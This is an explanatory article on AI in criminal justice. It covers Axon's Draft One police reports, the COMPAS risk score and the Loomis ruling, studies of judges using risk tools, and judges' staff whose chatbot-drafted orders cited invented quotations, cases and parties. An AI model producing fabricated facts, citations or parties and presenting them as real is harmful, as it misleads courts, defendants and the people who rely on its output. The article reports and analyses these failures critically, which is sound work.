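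A wrong street name or car colour would be a better test. Axon could plant such errors with little risk, because the software already blocks the submission of any report that still contains a planted sentence.

### How an officer became a frog

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing two rival AI report-writing products, Draft One and Code Four, when one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up dialogue from Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Accounts differ on which product wrote the draft and which film was playing. In an account in the AI Incident Database, an officer named Sever remembered the film as *Harry Potter*.

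A microphone picks up speech from a television as well as from witnesses. The model receives the words without a picture showing where they came from, so it may include the television's words in the report. ACLU (2024) warns that mistakes can accumulate, because speech recognition can mishear or invent words and the language model can then invent more.

Sever recalled thinking that the draft looked like an officer's own work until he got to the frog. Human review caught the error and the department corrected the report, but a reader could tell that an officer had not become a frog without remembering the incident. If a crime drama had been on, the draft might have included a threat or a gun, which an officer could easily have overlooked in an account of a tense visit. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have seen a more ordinary error. According to GeekWire, an "otherwise excellent report"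 mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

### The missing first drafts

To find out how well officers correct such errors, a department would need to compare the drafts with the finished reports. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published an investigation, based on police records and Axon's manuals, which found that Draft One did not keep the first draft. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices".

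Once the officer closed the software's window, nobody could tell which sentences the model had written. If a report described a threatening gesture, the officer might have seen it, or the model might have inferred it from what people said. The software's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

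Many departments could not list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. But the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025, because its reports carried a searchable disclosure line. Axon had better information than some of its customers. When Frederick's police needed a list for a journalist, the company first told them to go through each officer's log, then exported the data from its own records.

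An Axon director defended the missing drafts by pointing out that officers who use a word processor do not have to save every version. The comparison is weak because deletions from an AI draft, unlike an officer's revisions of their own words, may show that the software invented something. Axon gives a better reason in its guide, saying it does not want copies of reports outside the department's own records system. But a department could keep the first draft in that system too. EFF, which wants police to stop using AI for reports, asked Axon for further clarification and had received no answer when it published.

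The product has changed since then. In a newsletter, Axon (2025) announced warnings about poor transcripts and an option to add details after an incident. Both of its 2026 guides list an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so Axon has evidently added a way to keep first drafts. That answers EFF's main technical objection, but it helps a defendant only if the department keeps the drafts and the defence can get them.

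### Does Draft One save time?

Axon has promoted Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut the time spent writing reports by 82 per cent. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, doubted the figure because it came from officers' own estimates. KQED's figures from the same department are eight minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without, a cut of about 65 per cent.

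Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from when an officer opened the form to when they submitted it. They found no significant difference in time between the two groups.

The trial could have missed a modest saving. In the main analysis, officers with Draft One took 30 minutes less per report, but times varied so much that the margin of error runs from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. A version that gives less weight to extremely long times found a saving of 2 per cent, with a range from about 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower. An 82 per cent saving is far outside that range. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

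One explanation is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also fill in separate entries for each witness and piece of evidence. If the narrative takes 20 minutes of a 50-minute report, even an instant and perfect draft would save no more than 40 per cent of the time. The trial covered only one department, and it used an early version of the software, so a newer version might do better.

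Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the product after a three-month trial that did not save significant time. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts took up some of the time saved by generating them, according to EFF. A department that wants to save a lot of time therefore has a reason to switch off the safeguards that slow officers down.

### Are the reports any good?

In 2026 Adams and other researchers asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from the Manchester trial without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors had been approving reports for almost 22 years on average, but they did no better than chance at identifying the 20 Draft One reports.

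The supervisors gave the two groups of reports similar ratings overall, but rated the AI reports as less accurate. According to the ACLU, Adams says the accuracy ratings fell from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The supervisors also found the AI reports less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from audio of the incident. Yet they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22 per cent.

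The accuracy result is suggestive but not conclusive. It reflects how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors. If there were no real difference, a result that strong would arise by chance about one time in 26, and testing several qualities made a chance finding more likely. The researchers point out that all six estimates were unfavorable to AI, but the ratings came from the same people reading the same reports, so they are not independent evidence.

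The equal approval rates count against the ACLU's conclusion that experienced managers are not fooled by polished AI prose. A supervisor who senses that AI-drafted reports are less accurate but approves such reports just as often is not an effective second check.

Axon's own study (2024) reported better terminology and coherence in AI-drafted reports. Those reports could still be less accurate, since language models are best at writing fluently. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* covers a different tool, used in Britain to draft witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. It reports that the drafts contained invented details and were harder to read than officers' own.

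### A prosecutor's refusal and two state laws

King County's prosecutors announced in September 2024 that they would not accept any police narrative written with AI help, whether from Draft One or ChatGPT. Their spokesman told FOX 13 Seattle (*Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*) that they did not want a simple AI error to spoil good police work. The refusal is powerful because the police need prosecutors to bring charges. But if supervisors cannot recognise an AI report, prosecutors probably can't either, so the rule depends on officers being honest about how they wrote their reports.

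Utah and California instead require police to disclose their use of AI. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police record that generative AI helped to create, and requires the author to certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524 has applied since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, a report written with AI must name the program and state that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The officer must verify the facts, and the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.

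| What the law requires police to record | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| That AI helped to write the report | Yes | Yes |
| Which program the officer used | No | Yes |
| Which recordings the program used | No | Yes |
| What the first draft said | No | Yes |
| What the officer typed or dictated into the program | No | No |
| Which safeguards were switched on | No | No |

California's law would let a defence lawyer ask an officer why a sentence in the report differs from the draft, or how an invented sentence was missed in the review. But the law does not give the defence a copy of the draft, so the lawyer must obtain it under the ordinary rules on sharing evidence. Under the law, a draft is also not an officer's statement, so the defence probably cannot treat a mistake in it as something the officer said. This is fair to an officer who corrected the mistake.

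The first draft may also be misleading. If an officer rejects it and generates another, the law does not require the agency to keep the second one, and anyone comparing the first draft with the final report would attribute the software's changes to the officer. Draft One does not store the details an officer types or dictates either. If a draft mentions a knife that nobody mentioned on the recording, the court may be unable to tell whether the officer added that detail or the model invented it.

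The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish which safeguards they used and which ones staff could turn off. The bill specifically mentioned minimum edits and deliberate errors. The state Senate passed it 28 to 0, but the House killed it on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

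### Rules for a product, and models that can do anything

California's law covers programs that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An officer who types notes into ChatGPT and asks for a police report may fall outside that definition, although the result could have the same faults. Draft One's safeguards don't apply to a general chatbot either. In Seattle, a sergeant acknowledged using AI after an August 2024 complaint alleged that the sergeant had written internal reports with the help of ChatGPT and Grammarly, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). The department had no AI policy at the time.

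Relins and Birks argue that rules should depend on the model inside a product, however narrow the product appears. Utah's broader wording comes closer to this, but it may require the same disclaimer on a report that an officer wrote alone and corrected with an AI grammar tool as on one that Draft One wrote almost entirely. If nearly every report carries the disclaimer, a judge will learn very little from it.

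AI-drafted reports are also hard to test, because a police narrative, unlike a face match, has no single correct version. A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for instance by leaving out that a suspect was confused or by calling one man "aggressive" and another "distressed" for the same behaviour. Test results also apply only to the version of the model tested, which the supplier can replace. Relins and Birks want police to stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers have developed suitable tests for each task.

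They also consider human review largely self-defeating, because a reviewer who can find every error must already know the right answer and hardly needs the draft. This is less true of police reports than of intelligence summaries, because the officer was at the scene and can recognise a false sentence without redoing the analysis. But the officer may not notice an omission, and may be writing up the fifth incident of a shift. A department that keeps its first drafts could check a sample of them against the video and count how many errors its officers had corrected.

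## The COMPAS risk score in sentencing

Before passing sentence, an American judge often reads a presentence report on the crime and the defendant's past. In some states the report also includes a computer-generated estimate of the risk that the defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the most widely used programs for producing these estimates. Its maker, Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed it to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision, but judges have also cited its scores when sending people to prison.

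COMPAS is far simpler than a language model. Northpointe keeps the formula secret, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it mostly adds up weighted factors, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026).

### What a score from 1 to 10 means

According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions, either taken from criminal records or given by the defendant. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". None is about race. The program gives separate scores for the risk of any new crime, violent crime and misconduct before trial. It also rates needs such as housing and drug treatment.

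Each score is a rank within a comparison group of other offenders, which Northpointe calls the norm group. According to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a 1 puts a person in the lowest tenth of the group and a 10 in the highest tenth. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 therefore means that about 70 per cent of the norm group were rated less risky and about 20 per cent riskier, not that the defendant has an 80 per cent chance of committing another crime.

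The actual chance depends on how often people in the group reoffend. If 10 per cent of a group later commit a violent crime, the rate among its top tenth might be 30 per cent. A defendant with a score of 10 would be in that top tenth and would still probably not commit a violent crime. ProPublica checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, against their records over the next two years. Only 20 per cent of those predicted to commit a violent crime had done so.

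The rank also changes with the norm group. The 2012 version offered eight norm groups, including men in jail and women on probation. The same raw score might rank as a 4 among prisoners but a 7 among people on probation. The guide warns that if a norm group is highly violent, a low score does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

Researchers often measure a risk score's accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The studies in Northpointe's guide found values between 0.65 and 0.74 for COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found a similar range. At 0.70, the person who did not reoffend has the higher score in three of every ten such pairs. A score with this accuracy can help an agency decide which of 1,000 people on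 probation to see most often, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

### How the score reached sentencing

Northpointe's guide says agencies use COMPAS for "the placement, supervision and case management of offenders". A probation officer could respond to a high score with weekly meetings and a place on a drug programme, but a judge who sees the same score at sentencing may take it as a reason for prison.

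Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges to use risk scores, told ProPublica that the scores don't show whether someone should go to prison. He said a man who had molested a child every day for a year could be rated low risk because he had a job, while a drunk man would look high risk because he was homeless. Boessenecker thought the scores were more useful for setting probation conditions.

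Wisconsin's corrections department introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the results to presentence reports. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, first heard of his score at his sentencing hearing in Barron County on 15 February 2013. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for crime in general. Judge James Babler said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal, and gave Zilly two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

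When Zilly appealed, a public defender called Tim Brennan, the co-creator of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and had "wanted to stay away from the courts". His opposition had softened over time, but he still disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler cut the prison term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have imposed originally without the score.

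By the judge's own account, COMPAS added six months to Zilly's sentence. That explains only part of the departure from the deal, because 18 months is still longer than the year the lawyers had agreed on.

### What *Loomis* allowed and forbade

In August 2013 another Wisconsin judge, Scott Horne, sentenced Eric Loomis for fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed Loomis had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

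Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his constitutional right to due process, or fair legal procedure, in three ways. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use the scores.

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the score's accuracy, because the formula is secret | He could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and argue that the score was wrong |
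| The score describes a group, but a sentence must fit the individual | A judge who weighs the score with other factors is still sentencing the individual |
| COMPAS takes a defendant's sex into account | Men and women reoffend at different rates, so this makes the score more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex |

The first answer is the least convincing because Loomis could have corrected the entry that gave him 12 earlier arrests, but he could not find out how much those arrests counted. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who supported the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. She also cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. If the study is right, courts could use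 a formula that anyone can inspect and lose little accuracy.

The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, as one factor among others, when they decide:

- whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison to an alternative
- whether the community can safely and effectively supervise an offender
- what conditions to attach to probation or supervision, and how to respond to violations.

Judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

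Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits. It must also give judges five written warnings:

- Northpointe has treated COMPAS as proprietary to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores are based on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
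- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the warnings as new evidence appeared. Wisconsin had already been looking at the problem of the national sample. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, an undated draft on the state's COMPAS assessments from 2012 and 2013, was meant to identify the best comparison group for Wisconsin's offenders.

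The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. Two thieves might have the same criminal record, but one scores 3 and the other 9 because he is unemployed and his friends use drugs. A judge may rely partly on the low score to keep the first man out of prison. If the second goes to prison because he lacks a low score, the score has helped determine who is imprisoned, which the court forbids. A similar problem arises if a judge uses the score to find that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community, because the usual alternative is prison.

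### Can a warning limit the effect of a number?

Loomis's presentence report included a warning against using risk scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor still told Judge Horne that the high scores were factors "in determining the appropriate sentence", and Horne cited the risk assessment when he ruled out probation.

Horne later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned the score. Horne may well have been right, but he could not rerun the hearing without the score, and a judge defending a sentence has a reason to say that the disputed evidence made no difference. When Babler was asked a similar question about Zilly's sentence, he thought the score had added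 six months.

The duty to give independent reasons is also a weaker check than it appears, because COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history. A defendant with a high score will usually have a record that a judge can cite as a separate reason, so the judge may count the same arrests twice. A similar problem arises when a witness picks out a facial recognition match, because the witness is judging the resemblance that the software has already found.

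Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is coherent but hard to apply, because a judge who has considered a score might not know how much it affected the sentence, and an appeals court can assess this only from the judge's explanation.

### What judges do with risk scores

The main studies of judges and risk scores measure how much scores and recommendations change decisions, mostly with tools other than COMPAS. None of them compares judges who received a *Loomis* warning with judges who did not.

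In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. In a 2018 article, Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient bail recommendations increased white defendants' advantage in getting lenient bail over Black defendants with identical risk scores. Because judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, the gap could grow even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, for example if judges in mostly white areas followed lenient advice more often than other judges.

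Virginia introduced a risk tool in the early 2000s because lawmakers wanted to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the tool, but that it did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety. Judges rejected 57 per cent of its recommendations to divert someone from prison, but only 27 per cent of its recommendations against diversion.

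Stevenson and Doleac set out to isolate the Virginia tool's effect, so their result is better evidence than the figures its supporters had cited. According to ProPublica, supporters had pointed out that judges using the tool in 2014 sent nearly half of the eligible defendants to alternatives to prison, and that the growth of the state's prison population had slowed from 31 per cent in the previous decade to 5 per cent since 2005. But many things affect a prison population, and those figures don't show how many of the defendants would have avoided prison anyway.

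Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the departures in Virginia were associated with age, marital status and employment, in each case towards leniency, and that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. A departure is not always a mistake. Youth, for example, raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. No similar argument justifies the longer sentences for Black defendants.

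### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and other researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and roughly eight facts about charges and criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The latest published analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

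If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done after release on a signature. But because assignment was random, the two halves should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If fewer such people appear among those released on a signature in one half, the judge must have required cash bail from more of them unnecessarily. The researchers can therefore compare errors between the two halves without knowing the total number of errors in either.

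The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts behind the decisions. The percentages below follow from them.

| Cases in which the judge required cash bail | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
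| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The recommendation apparently shifted some decisions towards cash bail and others towards release, and the changes almost cancelled out. The judge agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still required cash bail from 11 per cent of the people for whom it recommended release and released about half of those for whom it recommended bail. By comparison, Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in only about 10 per cent of cases.

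Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Nor would following it automatically have helped, because the PSA recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. How much this matters depends on the relative cost of the two kinds of error, which the researchers express as

$$R = m + \ell n$$

Here $m$ is the share of all cases in which the judge releases on a signature someone who then commits a new crime, $n$ is the share in which the judge requires cash bail unnecessarily, and $\ell$ is how bad an unnecessary bail is compared with a mistaken release. A lower $R$ is better. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly better than the PSA's if $\ell$ was at least 1.78. Below that, the data did not show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any value the researchers tested.

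Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these data as interim. They come from one county and concern bail, where the judge has fewer aims to balance than in sentencing. Llama 3, a 2024 language model, also did worse than the judge when the researchers had it make the same decisions, but newer models are much more capable. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, with no substantial effect on racial differences.

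These studies suggest that judges do not simply obey a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects have been modest at most, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. In Broward County, the sheriff's office adopted COMPAS to relieve a crowded jail. John Hurley, a judge there, told ProPublica that he had found the scores helpful when he was new but had not relied on them for a couple of years. Still, a small average effect across thousands of sentences can hide large effects on individuals, such as Zilly's extra six months.

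### The case for risk scores

Judges who sentence without a score also predict who will reoffend, often badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones.

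In simulations, Kleinberg's model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime, while reducing racial disparities. A judge's instincts are also at least as hard for a defendant to inspect as a secret formula. But the simulations assume that courts follow the model, which judges in the studies above often did not do. The model was more sophisticated than COMPAS or the PSA, and the Dane County result shows that a simpler tool can do worse than the judge it is meant to help.

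COMPAS's record on race is disputed because its critics and its maker use different definitions of fairness. ProPublica found that among people in Broward County who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias and defended the scores by citing predictive parity, meaning that people with the same label reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. Both findings can be true. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 30 per cent of those labelled low risk. If 600 people in the first group and 300 in the second are labelled high risk, the label is wrongly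 applied to 46 per cent of the people in the first group who never reoffend, but only 20 per cent in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both definitions. The data record arrests, not all crimes, so some of the difference in rates may also reflect where police make arrests. ProPublica's measure matters more when a high score can lead to prison, because it counts the people who would be locked up for crimes they were not going to commit.

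### COMPAS in law and use in 2025 and 2026

*Loomis* still sets the rules for Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so there is no national ruling on whether using a secret risk score at sentencing violates due process. By 2016, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Oklahoma had rules that called for risk assessments in at least some sentencing decisions, while other states, such as Idaho and Indiana, let judges use them. The European Union classifies some AI used in the justice system as high-risk and imposes extra duties on it.

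Courts have been slow to replace these tools with newer technology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review describes COMPAS and the PSA as prominent American examples and finds that most risk tools in use still rely on older statistical methods. The review found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. One reason may be that such models are harder to explain. Another is that the inputs are mostly a few simple facts, such as age and number of arrests, and a more complex model can learn little more from them.

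Anthropic's ban on systems that suggest criminal justice decisions would prohibit a company from building a successor to COMPAS on Claude. The ban is stricter than *Loomis*, which lets a judge consider the score as long as something else in the record supports the sentence.

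## Chatbots in judges' chambers

Defendants can see a COMPAS score in the presentence report, but a decision may contain no sign that the judge's staff used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. In July 2025, lawyers told two US federal judges that their decisions contained invented quotations or facts. In October, after a senator questioned them, both judges said their staff had used AI.

### How a chatbot gets into a decision

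A federal judge's chambers usually include law clerks, many of them recent graduates, and sometimes student interns. They research the law, summarise the parties' filings and write first drafts. A chatbot can help with all of this work.

The best-known risk is in legal research. A language model without access to a legal database writes a citation as it writes any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. Citations follow a rigid format of names, volume and page number, so an invented one looks like a real one. Research programs made for lawyers search a collection of real cases and write an answer from the results, but even these invent material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

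Errors in drafts and summaries can be harder to see. A chatbot asked to write the background of a case may invent a plausible fact to fill a gap. A summary of a 60-page brief may leave out the argument that should have decided the case, and the judge won't notice without reading the brief.

The suppliers' terms do little to prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic require human review for some legal uses, but they can't easily tell whether a question about securities law comes from a student writing an essay or an intern drafting a ruling, so the judge's own rules matter more. A judge can forbid staff to use AI, or require someone to check every citation before a decision is entered in the court's record of the case. Software can quickly confirm that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words, but someone has to read the case to see whether it supports the point.

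### The Neals and Wingate orders

Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate on 6 October 2025. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) replied two weeks later through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Opinion of 30 June 2025 in a shareholders' suit against CorMedix, a drug company | Order of 20 July 2025 temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes |
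| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, for drafting from information on the docket |
| Rule against it | A spoken ban in chambers and a ban by the law school | None mentioned in Wingate's letter |
| Check skipped | Several levels of review, including citation checking | Several levels of review, including citation checking |
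| Who raised the errors | The defendants' lawyers, 22 days later | The state's lawyers, two days later |

The CorMedix opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made. It also quoted passages that do not appear in the court decisions it cited and misstated the outcomes of some cases, according to Grassley (2025). The lawyers who listed these errors did not mention AI, and Judge Neals's corrected opinion reached the same result (Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*).

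Neals described the episode as "unforeseeable", but he had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, presumably because he foresaw errors like these. He has since put the ban in writing. His letter also cautions that ordinary legal research tools now include AI that staff cannot avoid using. A clerk who obeys the ban could therefore still copy an invented case from a permitted tool. Neals's own citation checker also includes AI, so his clerks have to verify its results.

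Both judges say someone posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Neither explains how that happened. Their letters, dated a day apart, share several sentences almost word for word, including a description of "a draft that should have never been docketed". The explanation may be true in both cases, but the judges, or people advising them, probably did not write the letters independently.

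Wingate's account is harder to accept. He said the clerk had used Perplexity only to compile public information on the docket, but such a summary should at least have got the parties right, and the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order also quoted four phrases that do not appear in the state law and cited declarations from four people who may not exist.

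After the state's lawyers complained, Wingate's court replaced the order with a corrected version that still cited a nonexistent Fourth Circuit case. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation in July 2025. In October Wingate wrote to the Administrative Office that a second clerk would now review every draft and that staff would print and attach all cited cases. His letter did not mention the invented case, which printing the cited cases would have exposed.

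Wingate also removed the original order from public view because he thought a flawed order would confuse people. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Mississippi, saw it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. The appeals judges said they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have it (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

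On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit removed Wingate from the case and overturned a longer-lasting injunction he had issued in August 2025. The state law can take effect once the plaintiffs can no longer seek a rehearing, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). The majority objected to Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent as well as to the invented material, so AI was not the only reason it removed him. The court imposed no penalty on him, although lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to a disciplinary body.

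Opposing lawyers caught the errors in both cases, which was partly luck. They knew what their clients had said and whom they were suing or defending. Someone without a lawyer might have assumed that a federal judge's citations were genuine.

Perplexity told FedScoop that its answers had been 1.84 per cent inaccurate on the day it was asked, and that users should check an AI assistant's work. If that were the chance of an error in each of 30 independent citations, the chance of at least one error in an order would be

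$$1 - (1 - 0.0184)^{30} \approx 0.43$$

The company did not measure legal citations, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But an error rate that sounds small for a single answer can produce a mistake in nearly half of long orders.

### A Colombian ruling on a judge's use of ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a case in which the judge had disclosed his use of a chatbot. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, ruled for the family of an autistic boy in a dispute with a health insurer over the cost of his treatment. The ruling included Padilla's questions to ChatGPT and its answers, one of which addressed whether the boy was legally exempt from certain fees.

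In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that Padilla had not violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It held that AI may assist judges but not replace their reasoning, and that judges must be open about using it and check its output. It also told the body that administers the country's courts to write guidelines on using AI.

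The distinction between deciding and confirming a decision is reasonable but, as with the COMPAS score in *Loomis*, hard to verify. If ChatGPT's answer had contradicted Padilla's decision, he might have changed his mind or ignored the answer. The court could examine his use of the chatbot only because he had published the exchange.

### What the citation database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill. An earlier copy, from April, listed 1,352. Courts may have become better at spotting invented material, so the growth does not prove that lawyers are submitting it more often.

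Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. An opponent's accusation is not enough. It covers false citations and other invented arguments, but leaves out fake citations that no court has linked to AI.

The total therefore consists almost entirely of errors by lawyers and people representing themselves, because judges are not parties to their cases. Charlotin makes an exception for some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a "judgment call". The number of judges' errors in the database depends partly on Charlotin's discretion, and dividing it by 2,184 would not show how often judges make such mistakes.

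Judges' errors are also less likely to come to light than lawyers'. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing side and the judge both have a reason to look it up, but when a judge cites one, the losing side has to notice and then tell the judge or pay for an appeal. The lawyers in the CorMedix case reported false quotations without mentioning AI, and the public might never have heard Neals's account of the cause without Grassley's letter.

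### How many judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of AI use by American federal judges. In late 2025 the researchers wrote to 502 randomly chosen judges, from bankruptcy courts to courts of appeals, and 112 replied. Of these, 61.6 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4 per cent used one daily and 17 per cent weekly (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026).

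The low response rate leaves the true share of judges who use AI uncertain. About 69 of the judges who replied used it. If none of the 390 who did not reply used it, the true share would be 14 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

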